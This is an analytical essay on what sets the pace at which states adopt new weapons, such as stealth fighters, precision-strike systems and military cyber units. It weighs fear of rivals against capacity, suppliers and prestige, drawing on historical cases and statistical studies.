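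A stolen blueprint shows what the finished part looks like, but not which alloys cracked, which tests exposed the cracks, or how a change to the radar upset the cooling system. Engineers learn this by building and testing, so an imitator needs much the same laboratories, test ranges and experienced staff as the original developer, and saves little time or money. Chinese spies have had access to American designs. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, pleaded guilty in a US court to helping hackers steal data on the F-22 and F-35.

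Dates of entry into service support the contrast. Germany's *Nassau* entered service less than three years after *Dreadnought*. China's J-20 stealth fighter, which at first used Russian engines, entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22.

But *Nassau* had piston engines instead of turbines and was slower than *Dreadnought*, so the comparison applies a higher standard to China than to Germany. Germany in 1905 was also an industrial power that made more steel than Britain, while China was still a poor country when it began work on the J-20 in the 1990s. Some of the difference in speed must come from this gap in industry and wealth rather than from complexity. Twelve years may be fast for a state with China's resources, even if it is slow for a copy. Apart from the United States, only China and Russia had put stealth fighters of their own design into service by 2025, ahead of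 several richer countries with excellent engineers and less to fear from the US Air Force.

Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis in *Correspondence* (2019). Horowitz's own theory suggests one limit to the Gillis' argument, which is that the top fighter jet is close to the worst case for imitation because it is expensive and has almost no civilian market. He has since emphasised the opposite kind of weapon, describing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz* an era of "precise mass", in which commercial manufacturing, AI and fifty-year-old guidance technology let essentially any country obtain accurate weapons. A rival can also threaten an F-22 without copying it, by destroying the runway with a missile.

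### Suppliers and allies

A state that can't build a weapon may still be able to buy it, as Brazil did when it bought an early dreadnought from Britain before any of its rivals had one. A state that imports weapons can adopt them quickly without fear of falling behind, as long as someone is willing to sell.

They can also help a state that is trying to catch up. Testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* (2014) attributed China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing and to foreign components and technology obtained through trade and espionage. The Diplomat's *Without Foreign Military Tech, Where Would China's Military Be?* (2016) argued that most Chinese military technology still depended on foreign systems, though this was changing fast. This qualifies the Gillis' argument, because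 a country can buy an engine without knowing how to make one.

Suppliers can also make a frightened state wait. During the 1980s Taiwan wanted American F-16 fighters, but Washington, which had promised Beijing in 1982 that it would gradually reduce arms sales to the island, refused to sell them. Taiwan developed its own fighter with American technical help. In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16s, and the first arrived in 1997. Taiwan had feared China throughout, so its fear can't explain why the aircraft came in the 1990s rather than the 1980s. Rivalry did play some part in the American decision, because China had just received its first Su-27 fighters from Russia, which strengthened Taiwan's case. Bush was also running for re-election and announced the sale at the Texas factory that made the F-16.

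A country may refuse to sell a weapon even to a close ally. Japan was rich, technically advanced and worried about China, but it never got the F-22 because Congress banned exports of the plane in the late 1990s.

Alliances can speed up or slow down adoption. An ally may supply weapons or training, as Britain did when it trained naval airmen for Japan, its ally until 1923. It may also offer protection that makes the weapon unnecessary. Horowitz argues that many states able to build nuclear weapons chose to rely on the United States instead. A researcher who ignores allies would see frightened, capable states that did not adopt, and might wrongly conclude that fear has no effect. Researchers can test parts of this argument using data on drone exports and Nadiya Kostyuk's findings on alliances and cyber forces.

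Any such test is difficult because suppliers choose their customers. Great powers often arm states that share an enemy with them, so a study may find that access matters when the enemy caused both the sale and the wish to buy. The most useful evidence comes from changes in supply unrelated to the buyer. After the Soviet collapse in 1991, for example, Russian arms factories badly needed foreign customers. If both buyers who feared a rival and buyers who did not adopted faster once Russian weapons became available, access would be the better explanation.

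### Weapons as marks of statehood

States may also buy weapons because modern states are expected to have them, an argument the sociologists Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman developed in the 1990s. *The very model of the major modern military* (Eyre 1997) compares advanced weapons to a flag because both show that a country is a proper sovereign state. In its study of weapons purchases between 1960 and 1990, countries more involved in the "world cultural system" were more likely to acquire the standard modern armed forces.

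If Eyre is right, a weapon can spread quickly among states that have no particular enemy. Its appearance should also matter. A supersonic jet flying over a parade is a better symbol than a lorry or an ammunition store, so purchases of jets should depend more on the desire for prestige, and purchases of dull but useful equipment should depend more on threats.

Thailand, for example, ordered the aircraft carrier *Chakri Naruebet* from a Spanish shipyard in 1992 and commissioned it in 1997, although no neighbour had a carrier. The official reasons included disaster relief and patrols at sea. Within a few years the ship rarely left port, largely for lack of money, and the navy retired its jets in 2006. Thailand therefore took only five years to get a carrier from abroad, but it never came close to being able to conduct carrier warfare. A dataset that lists only carrier owners would still rank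 Thailand ahead of Germany, which has none.

Imitation can also slow adoption. In his 2018 article, Horowitz cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish army, which after independence modelled itself on more powerful armies even when this did not suit its needs. Horowitz suggests that an air force might similarly keep a small fleet of expensive piloted aircraft, because that is what a serious air force is supposed to have, and neglect swarms of cheap drones.

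The prestige argument's main measure could stand for other things, since a country with many international ties probably also has more suppliers, more foreign training and better credit. Johnson and Shreve (2023), in *Status Inconsistency in Non-Democratic Regimes and the Import of Major Weapon Systems*, start from the observation that states regularly import major weapons they don't need for their security, and examine status as the motive. But what a state needs is a matter of judgement, and a government may know about dangers that outsiders discount. Documents from the time of purchase would be better evidence of motive than a judgement that the weapon was unnecessary.

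### The realist reply

Realists, who explain states' behaviour mainly by the struggle for security, answer that capacity and access can change. According to the Yale Review of International Studies, states usually spend between 1% and 10% of their national income on their armed forces, so a frightened government can multiply its military budget without getting any richer. Japan gave its naval airmen their own department while preparing for war with the United States. Taiwan kept asking for F-16s because of China. If threats lead governments to train engineers, reorganise their forces and court suppliers, then fear speeds up adoption partly by increasing capacity and access.

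States that pursue a military innovation may get it slowly or not at all. North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, got the nuclear bomb, but it needed about twenty years from starting its main reactor to its first test in 2006. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. Libya had oil money and bought centrifuge parts on the black market, yet it pursued nuclear weapons on and off for some three decades and gave up in 2003 with nothing close to a bomb. According to the same review, a defender of the threat argument would say that states that really want a military innovation will get it. The defender could add that Libya didn't "really" want the bomb, but then no case could count against the claim.

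A little algebra shows why ordinary statistics can miss what realists have in mind. Let h be the yearly chance that a state fields a weapon, let F be 1 if its leaders fear falling behind and 0 if they don't, and let K be its capacity. Suppose that

log h = a + bF + cK

K = k + mF

where m is the capacity that fear creates. Putting the second equation into the first gives

log h = (a + ck) + (b + cm)F.

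The full effect of fear is b + cm, but a study that holds capacity constant estimates only b. Suppose fear makes a government double its military research budget, which raises the yearly chance of fielding the weapon by 50%. If fear has no other effect, a study that controls for the budget will find no effect of fear. Without that control, the study will find the 50% increase, but its estimate may again include the effect of wealth.

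Researchers should measure capacity before the rival's breakthrough and every year after it. If realists are right, frightened states will start to spend more and hire more engineers than similar states that are not afraid, and will field the weapon sooner as a result. A forecaster needs to know more than the size of m, because a state can approve a new budget within a year but needs decades to train a generation of experienced engine designers.

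Researchers also need to know which states wanted the weapon. Austria, for example, has no aircraft carriers because it is landlocked and has little use for them. In *Authors' Response*, Gilli and Gilli (2015) argue that Horowitz's statistical test on suicide bombing, which covers 233 terrorist groups, has no measure of the incentive to adopt and so treats every group that didn't use suicide attacks as unable to do so. They also object to his measure of organisational age, which counts from a group's founding to 2006 even if the group lasted only a year. Of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic, 18 were founded after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and may have formed with suicide attacks already in mind.

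The Gillis added a measure of incentive, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. Groups facing more heavily armoured armies were more likely to use suicide attacks, and in seven of nine models the effect of organisational age was no longer statistically significant. Horowitz replied that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so armoured vehicles are a poor measure of their incentives. His objection is reasonable, and the Gillis accept that the measure is imperfect. They also agree that organisation limits the spread of other military innovations. But the result shows that a capacity effect can shrink once researchers try to measure motive.

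The records that would settle the matter for states are hard to get. Researchers would need separate dates for the decision, the first equipped unit and full use, as well as a list of the requests that suppliers turned down. Public data on the arms trade mostly record what suppliers delivered, so a state that feared a rival and was refused a weapon looks the same as a state that never asked for one.

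### Where the two views part

Both views accept that poor states adopt expensive weapons less often and that threatened states arm more. They disagree on four narrower questions:

| Question | If rivalry sets the pace | If capacity and access do |
|---|---|---|
| Does a rival's lead speed up adoption? | States start sooner once a rival has the weapon or seems close to it | The rival's lead adds little once money, skills and suppliers are taken into account |
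| Does the lead matter apart from general hostility? | A state reacts more to a hostile rival that has the weapon than to an equally hostile one that doesn't | Hostility may raise military spending, but who leads in the weapon makes little difference |
| Can fear make up for missing capacity? | Frightened states build the capacity or find a supplier soon enough to matter | Frightened states that lack both start programmes and then stall |
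| Does fear move fielding or only plans? | Working equipment reaches units sooner | Announcements and budgets come sooner, but deliveries don't |

The effect of fear may vary by weapon. Fear should affect fielding most when a weapon is cheap, available to buy and easy to fit into existing units, because then the government's own hesitation is almost the only obstacle. For a weapon like the aircraft carrier, fear could double the number of programmes without changing the number of working carrier fleets for twenty years.

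## Precision weapons: do states speed up when a rival pulls ahead?

In early 1991, television viewers around the world watched American guided bombs hit Iraqi buildings. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts 2013) reports that F-117 stealth aircraft flew only 2% of the air campaign's sorties (single flights by one aircraft) but struck 40% of the strategic targets. A Pentagon panel later calculated that a ton of guided munitions was typically as effective as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones.

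More than twenty years after this war, Watts wrote that long-range precision strike was still "a virtual monopoly of the U.S. military". Waltz's argument about imitation implies that other states should have rushed to acquire such weapons after seeing a rival use them, and many American analysts expected them to.

Guided weapons did spread. By 2013 at least ten countries, including India, Iran and South Korea, made short-range ones, and many of them would sell to anyone who could pay. The network that finds a moving target and hits it before it leaves spread much less. A crew can bomb a fixed target, such as a telephone exchange, using a map and last week's photographs. To hit a missile launcher that will drive off within minutes, an army needs a sensor that sees it, someone who can decide quickly, a weapon within reach, and links between all three that keep working in a war.

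The Americans didn't have a complete network of this kind in 1991 either. They had almost no success against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, even when nearby aircrews saw a launch, and fewer than 8% of the munitions in the air campaign were guided. The war was an impressive demonstration of guided bombs, but it only partly demonstrated the reconnaissance-strike complex, so a cautious general in another country could reasonably have waited for more evidence.

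The slow spread is also weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that fear speeds adoption, because few countries were both afraid of the United States and able to respond. Britain and France had the skills but would not spend the money, and the country they had fallen behind was their ally. Russia also had the skills but was short of money in the 1990s. Iraq, Libya and North Korea had good reason to be afraid but little ability to respond. China was almost the only state with the motive, the money and, eventually, the engineers.

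The United States adopted precision weapons fastest, although it had no rival to catch up with. In the 2003 air campaign against Iraq, over 60% of American munitions were guided. Much of the increase in guided munitions came from a kit costing about $27,000 that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one. When the war in Afghanistan used up about half the stock of kits in nine weeks, the Pentagon raised production from 750 a month to 2,000, and in 2003 it opened a second production line to reach 5,000 a month.

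Even this pace was slow compared with that of many older weapons. Hariri and Wingender (2025) observe in *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* that once a state starts to adopt a new weapon, it usually replaces the old ones quickly. Russia adopted a new magazine rifle in 1891 and had two million within five years. The US Air Force first used laser-guided bombs in combat in 1968, but most of its bombs were still unguided 23 years later.

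Watts's description of an American monopoly is now out of date. In October 2015 Russian ships in the Caspian Sea fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria. By 2024 even poor states and armed groups could acquire basic precision-strike capabilities (Horowitz and Schwartz 2024, *Stealth and Scale*). The Houthis in Yemen were making their own versions of an Iranian attack drone. Weak states already had good reason to fear American air power in the 1990s, so the cheap technology behind what Horowitz calls "precise mass" explains the timing better than fear does.

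### The inverted U

Horowitz and Schwartz argue that, in the decades before precision weapons became cheap, fear of rivals could discourage a state from building them as well as spur it on. In their account, a state builds most when its rivals are middling. It has no need to hurry if they have very little, and if they are far ahead, it can't hope to match them and will spend its money on something else. Most earlier research assumed that the stronger a state's rivals are, the more it will build.

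They tested this by scoring countries from 1980 to 2017 on eight parts of the reconnaissance-strike complex: ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, bombers, fighter aircraft, submarines, satellites, precision-guided munitions, and equipment for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The scores reflect how sophisticated a country's systems are, including their range, payload and speed, but not how many it owns.

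States whose rivals had moderate capability had more than twice the capability of states whose rivals had very little or a great deal. The result held when Horowitz and Schwartz used narrower measures and a broader one close to general military power.

A curve of this shape is easy to miss. Suppose that a state's own score is

2 + 1.2r − 0.12r²

where r is its rivals' score on a scale from 0 to 10 (the numbers are invented). The state scores 2 if its rivals are at 0, 5 if they are at 5, and 2 again if they are at 10. A researcher who fitted a straight line to evenly spread data from this curve would get a flat one, and would conclude that rivals' capability makes no difference. Some studies that found no effect of a rival's strength may have had this problem.

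Horowitz and Schwartz took the idea partly from the economics of competition, where Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found an inverted U among British firms. In their model, a firm decides how hard to innovate by comparing its profit now with its profit after a successful innovation. Here is an example with invented profits:

| | Weak competition | Fierce competition |
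|---|---|---|
| Profit of each firm when two are level | 40 | 10 |
| Profit of a leader | 60 | 60 |
| Profit of a laggard | 0 | 0 |
| Gain to a level firm from pulling ahead | 20 | 50 |
| Gain to a laggard from drawing level | 40 | 10 |

Fierce competition gives firms that are level with their rivals a strong reason to innovate, since innovating could help them escape it. It discourages laggards, because catching up would put them in a price war. More industries contain level firms when competition is weak, so extra competition raises innovation overall. Once competition is fierce, more industries consist of a leader and a laggard, and extra competition lowers overall innovation.

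Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that others often cited, and measured competition, c, as one minus the average profit margin. Leaving aside differences between industries and years, they estimated

log(expected patents) = 387.46c − 204.55c²

Predicted patenting peaks at c = 387.46 / (2 × 204.55) ≈ 0.947, or a profit margin of about 5%. By the same equation, an industry with a 10% margin would produce about 36% fewer patents than one at the peak. The estimates barely changed when the study used privatisations, the European single market and competition rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation was unlikely to have caused.

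The analogy between firms and armed forces is looser than the shared curve suggests, because the horizontal axis shows how intensely firms compete in the economic model but how capable the rivals are in Horowitz and Schwartz's work. The idea that a large gap discourages the one behind does carry over, though the effect may be weaker for states. A firm that is behind earns little until it catches up, but a country with fifty accurate missiles can threaten an airfield even if its enemy has five thousand.

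A laboratory experiment gives another reason to doubt that falling behind always discourages investment. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues had people make investment decisions as competing firms. More competition raised investment by firms that were level with their rivals and cut it among firms that were behind, especially when the time horizon was short. Rivalries between states often last for decades, so a government that expects to face the same enemy in thirty years may keep investing when a firm would give up.

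The low scores on the right-hand side of the curve, where states face the most advanced rivals, could also come from a lack of money and access, even if those states wanted to match their rivals. They include many enemies of the United States, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Most of these enemies have been poor, and Western suppliers would not sell to them. Statistical controls for wealth help account for the lack of money but not much for the lack of access, because being an enemy of the United States is what cuts a country off from those suppliers.

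But officials on both sides have described discouragement as deliberate. Stephen Cambone, a senior Pentagon official under Donald Rumsfeld, said the message to potential adversaries was to stay out of such competition "because you cannot succeed there". Mohammad Ali Jafari, who commanded Iran's Revolutionary Guards from 2007 to 2019, said Iran chose asymmetric warfare because its enemy had considerable technological abilities. Both men had reasons to say this, since Cambone was defending an expensive strategy and Jafari would have found it hard to say publicly that Iran had no choice. Horowitz and Schwartz conclude only that the American lead "likely deterred" some countries.

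The scores measure capability, not how quickly states adopt weapons, but researchers could study speed by checking how much a state's score rises in the ten years after a rival's score jumps.

### Smart bombs and cruise missiles

Two narrower studies also look at what kind of state is under threat. In one of them, *Who Gets Smart?*, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz found a link between internal threats and guided bombs that fear of falling behind doesn't explain well. A government fighting rebels wants the bombs because they are useful in that fight. It isn't trying to catch up with anyone, since rebels rarely have an air force, let alone guided bombs.

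Kahn and Horowitz also found that the effect of threats depended on a state's type of government and its tendency to ratify treaties on the law of war. A simple model of such an interaction is

log-odds of acquiring = a + bT + dL + eTL

where T is the level of threat and L is the state's commitment to the law of war. The effect of one more unit of threat is then b + eL, so it differs from state to state. The reasoning behind this is that a guided bomb gives a law-abiding government two benefits, since it is more likely to hit the target and less likely to kill people nearby. If so, equally frightened governments will not be equally keen on the weapon.

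*Climbing the Ladder* (Early, Fahrenkopf and colleagues, 2022) studied the sophistication of states' land-attack cruise missiles between 1991 and 2015. It used a selection model, which first estimates which states have any such missiles and then, allowing for that, what makes some arsenals more advanced than others. Comparing only the states that have the missiles, without the first step, could mislead. A safe country that has them anyway probably has an unusually strong arms industry, so comparing it with a threatened owner would make threat look less important than it is.

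Insecure states had more sophisticated missiles, as did states with expertise in related technologies and states that were either very democratic or very authoritarian. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that agreed to restrict missile exports, also had more sophisticated missiles. Advanced producers are the countries most likely to be members, and members may find it easier to trade with each other.

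The study supports both views, because threat and know-how were each associated with better missiles. But "insecurity" covers any dangerous environment. Neither this result nor the one on bombs shows that states react to an enemy's lead in the same weapon.

### The Thanh Hoa bridge

The laser-guided bomb came out of the practical problem of destroying targets such as the Thanh Hoa bridge, which carried a road and a railway across a river south of Hanoi. The bridge was 540 feet long and rested on a concrete pillar 16 feet thick. Correll (2010), in *The Emergence of Smart Bombs*, calls the bridge the toughest target in North Vietnam. American aircraft first attacked it in April 1965. The United States flew nearly 900 sorties and lost 11 planes before bringing it down, according to The Economist's *Smart bombs have gone global* (2021).

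Texas Instruments began developing a laser-guided bomb for the US Air Force in 1965, and crews first tried it in combat in 1968. On 13 May 1972, aircraft carrying the new bombs wrecked the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam. In the 13 months from February 1972, the Air Force dropped nearly 10,500 of them, and by Watts's figures about half were direct hits. The bomb therefore took about three years to go from development to first combat use, and seven to reach large-scale use.

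Nobody was ahead of the United States in this technology, and North Vietnam had nothing like it. The Air Force wanted a bomb that would hit the bridge and let pilots stay further from the guns. American crews had already destroyed bridges in Burma with radio-guided bombs in 1944–45, and the Air Force tried bigger ones in Korea, but then it let the technology lapse. Wars seem to have driven this work more than rivalry did. Rivalry arguably still contributed, since Cold War spending had funded much of the laser research and Soviet-supplied defences made the bridge so dangerous to attack.

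Fear of a rival mattered more in the next stage. In the 1970s the United States worried that the Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks in Europe, but it didn't try to match them tank for tank. A 1975 study for the Pentagon suggested that very accurate conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones in many situations, and in 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started Assault Breaker. This programme used airborne radar to find armoured columns far behind the front and missiles to scatter guided bomblets over them. By December 1982, tests had shown that it could work.

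It took much longer to field. In the 1991 Gulf War the US Army fired about 30 of the missiles that grew out of this work, but they were too inaccurate to hit a particular tank. A later version carried submunitions that could find vehicles by sound, but it needed very good intelligence and cost nearly $1.7 million a round. The Army had 75 of these rounds in 2007, more than 15 years after the Soviet tank armies they were meant to stop had disappeared.

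### Ogarkov's warning

Soviet officers saw what these weapons could do before the Americans had them in service. They coined the term "reconnaissance-strike complex" and were writing about it at length by the early 1980s. They expected such systems to find and destroy targets almost in real time, with a 60% to 90% chance of a kill from each shot.

Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977, had special reason to worry about precision weapons. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on tanks, armoured vehicles and aircraft since the late 1960s, and he thought this had greatly reduced the threat from NATO. Precision weapons could make much of that investment useless. In May 1984 he wrote in the army's newspaper that new conventional weapons would become at least ten times more destructive and approach the effectiveness of nuclear ones.

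This is one of the clearest recorded examples of fear of falling behind. The fear was early and specific, it concerned a technology the rival was about to have, and the head of the General Staff felt it. If fear alone could speed up fielding, it should have done so here.

The Soviet Union had laser-guided bombs and missiles of its own by the end of the 1970s, within a decade of the Americans. It had more trouble with the computers. In March 1985 the CIA judged that Soviet digital computing was as much as ten years behind, in a report subtitled "Little Prospect for Catching Up". Mikhail Gorbachev took power the same month. In Watts's account, the computer gap and a failing economy led him to back away from the competition, and in December 1988 he announced that Soviet troops would begin leaving Eastern Europe.

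Gorbachev had many other reasons to retreat, including the war in Afghanistan and his hopes for reform at home, so the case doesn't prove that precision weapons made him do it. It also matters who was afraid. The leadership removed Ogarkov in September 1984, after he had pressed for more spending on new technology. If Evangelista is right that large Soviet programmes had to wait for orders from the top, Ogarkov's fear would not have been enough to start them while the politicians were less worried.

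The Soviet Union also collapsed only seven years after Ogarkov's article. The Americans, with better computers and more money, needed 13 years to get from the start of Assault Breaker to using weapons derived from it in a war. In a survival model, the Soviet Union would leave the data before anyone could see how long it would have taken. The case therefore shows only that fear didn't overcome a shortage of computers within seven years, and leaves open whether it could have done so given more time.

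### China's search for something quicker

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also studied the Gulf War closely. From 1993 they planned for "local wars under high-tech conditions". But the political scientist Fiona Cunningham argues that seeing the American lead was not enough to make China's leaders hurry.

Cunningham argues in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham* that leaders act urgently after a crisis with an adversary exposes a "leverage deficit", meaning that their forces would leave them in a weak bargaining position against that adversary. Otherwise they carry on with their existing plans.

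The first such crisis came in 1995, when the United States gave Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in protest. In a talk for the UCLA Burkle Center, Cunningham said the crisis convinced China's leaders, who had been unsure, that the United States would enter a war over Taiwan. In December 1995 they decided to build a larger conventional missile force with longer range and better accuracy.

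The second came in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war. Washington called it a mistake, but many Chinese leaders have never believed that. China's leader, Jiang Zemin, told the PLA to find more leverage urgently. China then turned to weapons such as cyberattacks (Cunningham 2022, *Strategic Substitution*). In the early 2000s Jiang also approved weapons against satellites, and in 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites in a test.

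Cunningham calls this "strategic substitution". China could have threatened to use nuclear weapons first, but its leaders doubted that a nuclear-armed United States would believe them. It could have built conventional forces able to defeat the Americans, but that might have taken decades. Missiles, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons would be ready sooner, and threats to use them would be more believable because they are less destructive than nuclear weapons. Senior figures also told the PLA and the arms industry not to copy foreign armed forces without adapting what they learned to China's situation.

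Her evidence is unusually good for a question about what leaders were thinking. She used hundreds of Chinese-language sources, including records of leaders' lives, and interviewed more than 50 Chinese experts. She starts each case well before the crisis to check that China already had the technical basis for the weapon but had not yet decided to pursue it. If so, the technology alone can't explain why China made the decision when it did.

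Two details support the capacity view. China had conventional missiles to fire in 1995 partly because the United States had pressed it to cancel missile exports to the Middle East. The PLA's missile force, which until then had operated only nuclear weapons, saw a chance to gain a new role. Aircraft could also have delivered conventional bombs, but in January 1996 a senior officer, Liu Huaqing, acknowledged that China's bombers were backward. Fear made China's search for a weapon urgent, but its choice depended heavily on what Chinese factories could already make.

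The results came at very different speeds. By 2012 China had an estimated 1,000 to 1,200 short-range ballistic missiles, which could reach fixed targets in Taiwan. Hitting an American aircraft carrier was a different matter. A missile fired at a ship 1,000 nautical miles away takes about ten minutes to arrive. In that time a carrier moving at 30 knots can travel five nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of

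π × 5² ≈ 79 square nautical miles.

China's anti-ship ballistic missile needs fresh information about its target during flight, which requires satellites or other sensors linked to it in almost real time. In July 2011 the PLA's chief of staff said the missile was still in the research stage. China displayed it at a parade in 2015, twenty years after the 1995 Taiwan crisis. Although China faced the same enemy throughout, it needed much longer for this missile than for a weapon that did not depend on a network.

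Cunningham's account and Horowitz and Schwartz's scale classify China's response differently. Cunningham sees accurate missiles as a substitute for forces that could win a conventional war. On Horowitz and Schwartz's scale, ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and satellites are three of the eight components, so the same purchases count as matching the United States. China also fits the inverted U badly, since it built up even though its main rival had the most advanced military in the world. Moderately advanced rivals, such as India and Taiwan, might explain some of the buildup, but the Chinese sources Cunningham cites are mostly about the United States.

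### Matching, substituting or giving up

Cunningham describes substitution as a stopgap that served China while its conventional forces improved. In 1999, China's leaders wanted something they could use in the next crisis, and a full American-style system was decades away. By the time she gave the interview, American analysts worried that a war over Taiwan might end in stalemate or worse for the United States.

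A state's response may therefore depend largely on whether it could match its rival before its leaders expect to need the weapon. Matching makes sense if it would take five years and leaders expect trouble in ten. If it would take thirty years, a frightened government will probably look for a substitute first. The United States did this in the 1970s, when it answered Soviet tanks with missiles and sensors. Watts notes that leaders in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea have seen nuclear weapons as a way to make up for weak conventional forces, so the substitute may even be older than the technology that caused the alarm. A government that cannot find an affordable substitute may give up, or wait for the price of the rival's weapon to fall, as the price of guided weapons did.

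These responses can look the same in a dataset that covers only the rival's weapon. North Korea, which built nuclear weapons, and a poor state that did nothing could both score low on precision strike, even though North Korea reacted strongly. To measure how much a rival's lead speeds up adoption, researchers would have to record everything a state started to build after the rival pulled ahead, and how long each took to reach its troops.

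## Cyber forces: is it rivalry, or the rival's capability?

A military cyber force is a unit of serving soldiers with the authority to defend, spy on or attack computer networks. Setting one up costs far less than building a reconnaissance-strike complex, and many more states have done it. In *Understanding the Proliferation of Cyber Capabilities*, Craig found that among 95 countries listed as victims of cyber operations, the number with such a unit rose from 5 in 2000 to 63 in 2017. With this many adopters, researchers can try to separate the effect of having rivals from the effect of having rivals who already possess the technology, which the studies of guided weapons do not do.

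### Rivals with and without a cyber unit

Craig's dissertation covers almost every state from 2000 to 2017. States had a military cyber unit in 9.5% of country-years. The figure was 31.5% when at least one of a state's rivals had a unit and 6.2% otherwise. This gap is weaker evidence of fear of falling behind than it appears, because a state with a capable rival is also likely to have more rivals in total, and many of the observations with a capable rival come from later years, when cyber units were becoming common everywhere.

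Craig therefore used logistic regression to compare otherwise similar states. He controlled for wealth, democracy, major-power status, the size of the IT industry, recent cyber incidents, rivalry with the United States, and the number of years since the invention of the World Wide Web. He measured skill by either the number of computer science papers a country published or its medals at international maths and programming Olympiads. He ran four versions of the model with different combinations of these measures.

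The number of rivals was statistically significant in all four versions. In the one he used to illustrate effect sizes, raising the number of rivals from its average by one standard deviation increased the probability of having a unit from 0.116 to 0.284. Only programming skill had a larger significant effect, increasing the probability from 0.115 to 0.329. Wealth made no significant difference once skill was in the model, so a poor country with good programmers was at little disadvantage.

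By contrast, the coefficient on the number of rivals with cyber units was negative in all four versions and never significant at the 5% level. When the number of such rivals rose by one standard deviation, the probability of having a unit fell from 0.126 to 0.091.

This is close to a direct test of fear of falling behind, because both counts are in the model together. Take two states with equally many rivals, equally good programmers and equally large IT industries. One of them has a rival with a cyber unit and the other doesn't. If leaders hurry because a rival is ahead, the first state should be more likely to have a unit of its own. The coefficients in the version above imply the following:

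| Change in a state's situation | Effect on its odds of having a cyber unit |
|---|---|
| It gains a rival that has no unit | Multiplied by 2.3 |
| One of its existing rivals sets up a unit | Multiplied by 0.53 |
| It gains a rival that already has a unit | Multiplied by 1.2 |

If fear of falling behind drove adoption, the middle figure would be well above 1. Craig concludes that cyber forces do not seem to follow the action-reaction pattern in Richardson's equations. He suggests that states set up cyber units because they have enemies, whether or not those enemies have cyber units too.

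### How a real reaction could disappear

The figure of 0.53 is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 1.7, so the data are compatible with a rival's new unit cutting a state's odds by more than four-fifths or raising them by 70%. The interval is wide partly because the two counts overlap. A state with three rivals that have cyber units must have at least three rivals, and when two causes move together, it is hard to separate their effects in a regression.

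Craig's results on civilian emergency teams, which help organisations deal with cyberattacks, are another reason to distrust the negative sign. In one of four versions, states whose rivals had military cyber units were significantly less likely to have such a team. A state might give up on matching a superior attacker, but it is hard to see why a rival's hackers would make it less keen to defend its own networks. The overlap between the two counts seems a likelier explanation.

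A more serious problem is that Craig modelled which countries have a cyber unit, not how soon they got one. Suppose Eastland and Westland are rivals. Eastland sets up a cyber unit in 2005 for its own reasons. This frightens Westland, which follows in 2010 and would not have done so otherwise.

| Years | Eastland | Westland |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | No unit; rival has none | No unit; rival has none |
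| 2005–2009 | Has a unit; rival has none | No unit; rival has one |
| 2010–2017 | Has a unit; rival has one | Has a unit; rival has one |

Across all years, a state facing a rival with a unit has its own in 16 of 21 country-years (76%), compared with 5 of 15 (33%) for a state without such a rival. That resembles Craig's raw figures. But units become more common over time, so a careful researcher would compare states within the same year. The two states differ only from 2005 to 2009, when the one with a capable rival is always the one without a unit. The within-year comparison therefore gives a negative result, even though Westland adopted its unit entirely out of fear.

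Craig's control for time, a count of years since the Web was invented, is cruder than a comparison within each year, but it pushes the result in the same direction. A survival model would avoid this problem because Eastland would leave the data once it had its unit, and the researcher would test only whether Westland's chance of starting one rose after 2005.

Craig's analysis has two smaller weaknesses. It fits a straight line, which could hide an inverted U like the one Horowitz and Schwartz found for precision weapons. And the version used for the table includes only 1,040 of his country-years, mainly because his measure of cyber incidents starts in 2005 and many countries do not enter the Olympiads.

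A newer test had the opposite result. Kirisci and Haskologlu (2025), in *How Does Military Professionalization Affect Cyber Capacity Development?*, studied when defence ministries first took on cybersecurity duties. The odds that a state's ministry did so were about 16 times as high if the state's adversaries had already started (a coefficient of 2.785 in the main model).

That model is better suited to studying speed, since its outcome is the start of the process rather than possession. But it doesn't control for how many adversaries a state has. A state with five enemies is more likely than a state with one to have an enemy that has started, so the result may just reflect Craig's rivalry effect. The 95% interval around the estimate of 16 is also very wide, from less than 2 to about 160. Kirisci and Haskologlu were mainly interested in how professional armed forces are, and their data on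 that end between 2005 and 2007. This left them with between 472 and 738 country-years, from a period when few states had started.

Craig's finding that general rivalry is associated with having a cyber force is fairly solid. It is still unclear whether a rival's own cyber force has an additional effect. To find out, researchers would need to combine the strengths of the two studies in a model of when states start cyber forces that includes both the number of rivals and the number of rivals that already have one.

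### From the first unit to a full command

Blessing's dissertation measures the speed of adoption directly by following 155 states month by month from 2000 to 2018. It records 89 moves from one stage of adoption to another. In 54 of these, a state adopted its first cyber force, and three of those states went straight to full implementation, meaning a force with an independent command.

| Stage | States observed in it | Average length |
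|---|---|---|
| Pre-adoption | 148 | 17.6 years |
| Introduction | 58 | 10.2 years |
| Modification | 7 | 6.2 years |
| Expansion | 12 | 4.9 years |

The record covers only 19 years, so these averages understate how long the earlier stages last. Of the 148 states that began in pre-adoption, 94 were still there at the end. The other 54 first adopted over roughly 2,600 country-years of waiting, a hazard of about 2% a year. If that rate stayed constant, half of the states would still have no cyber force after 33 years.

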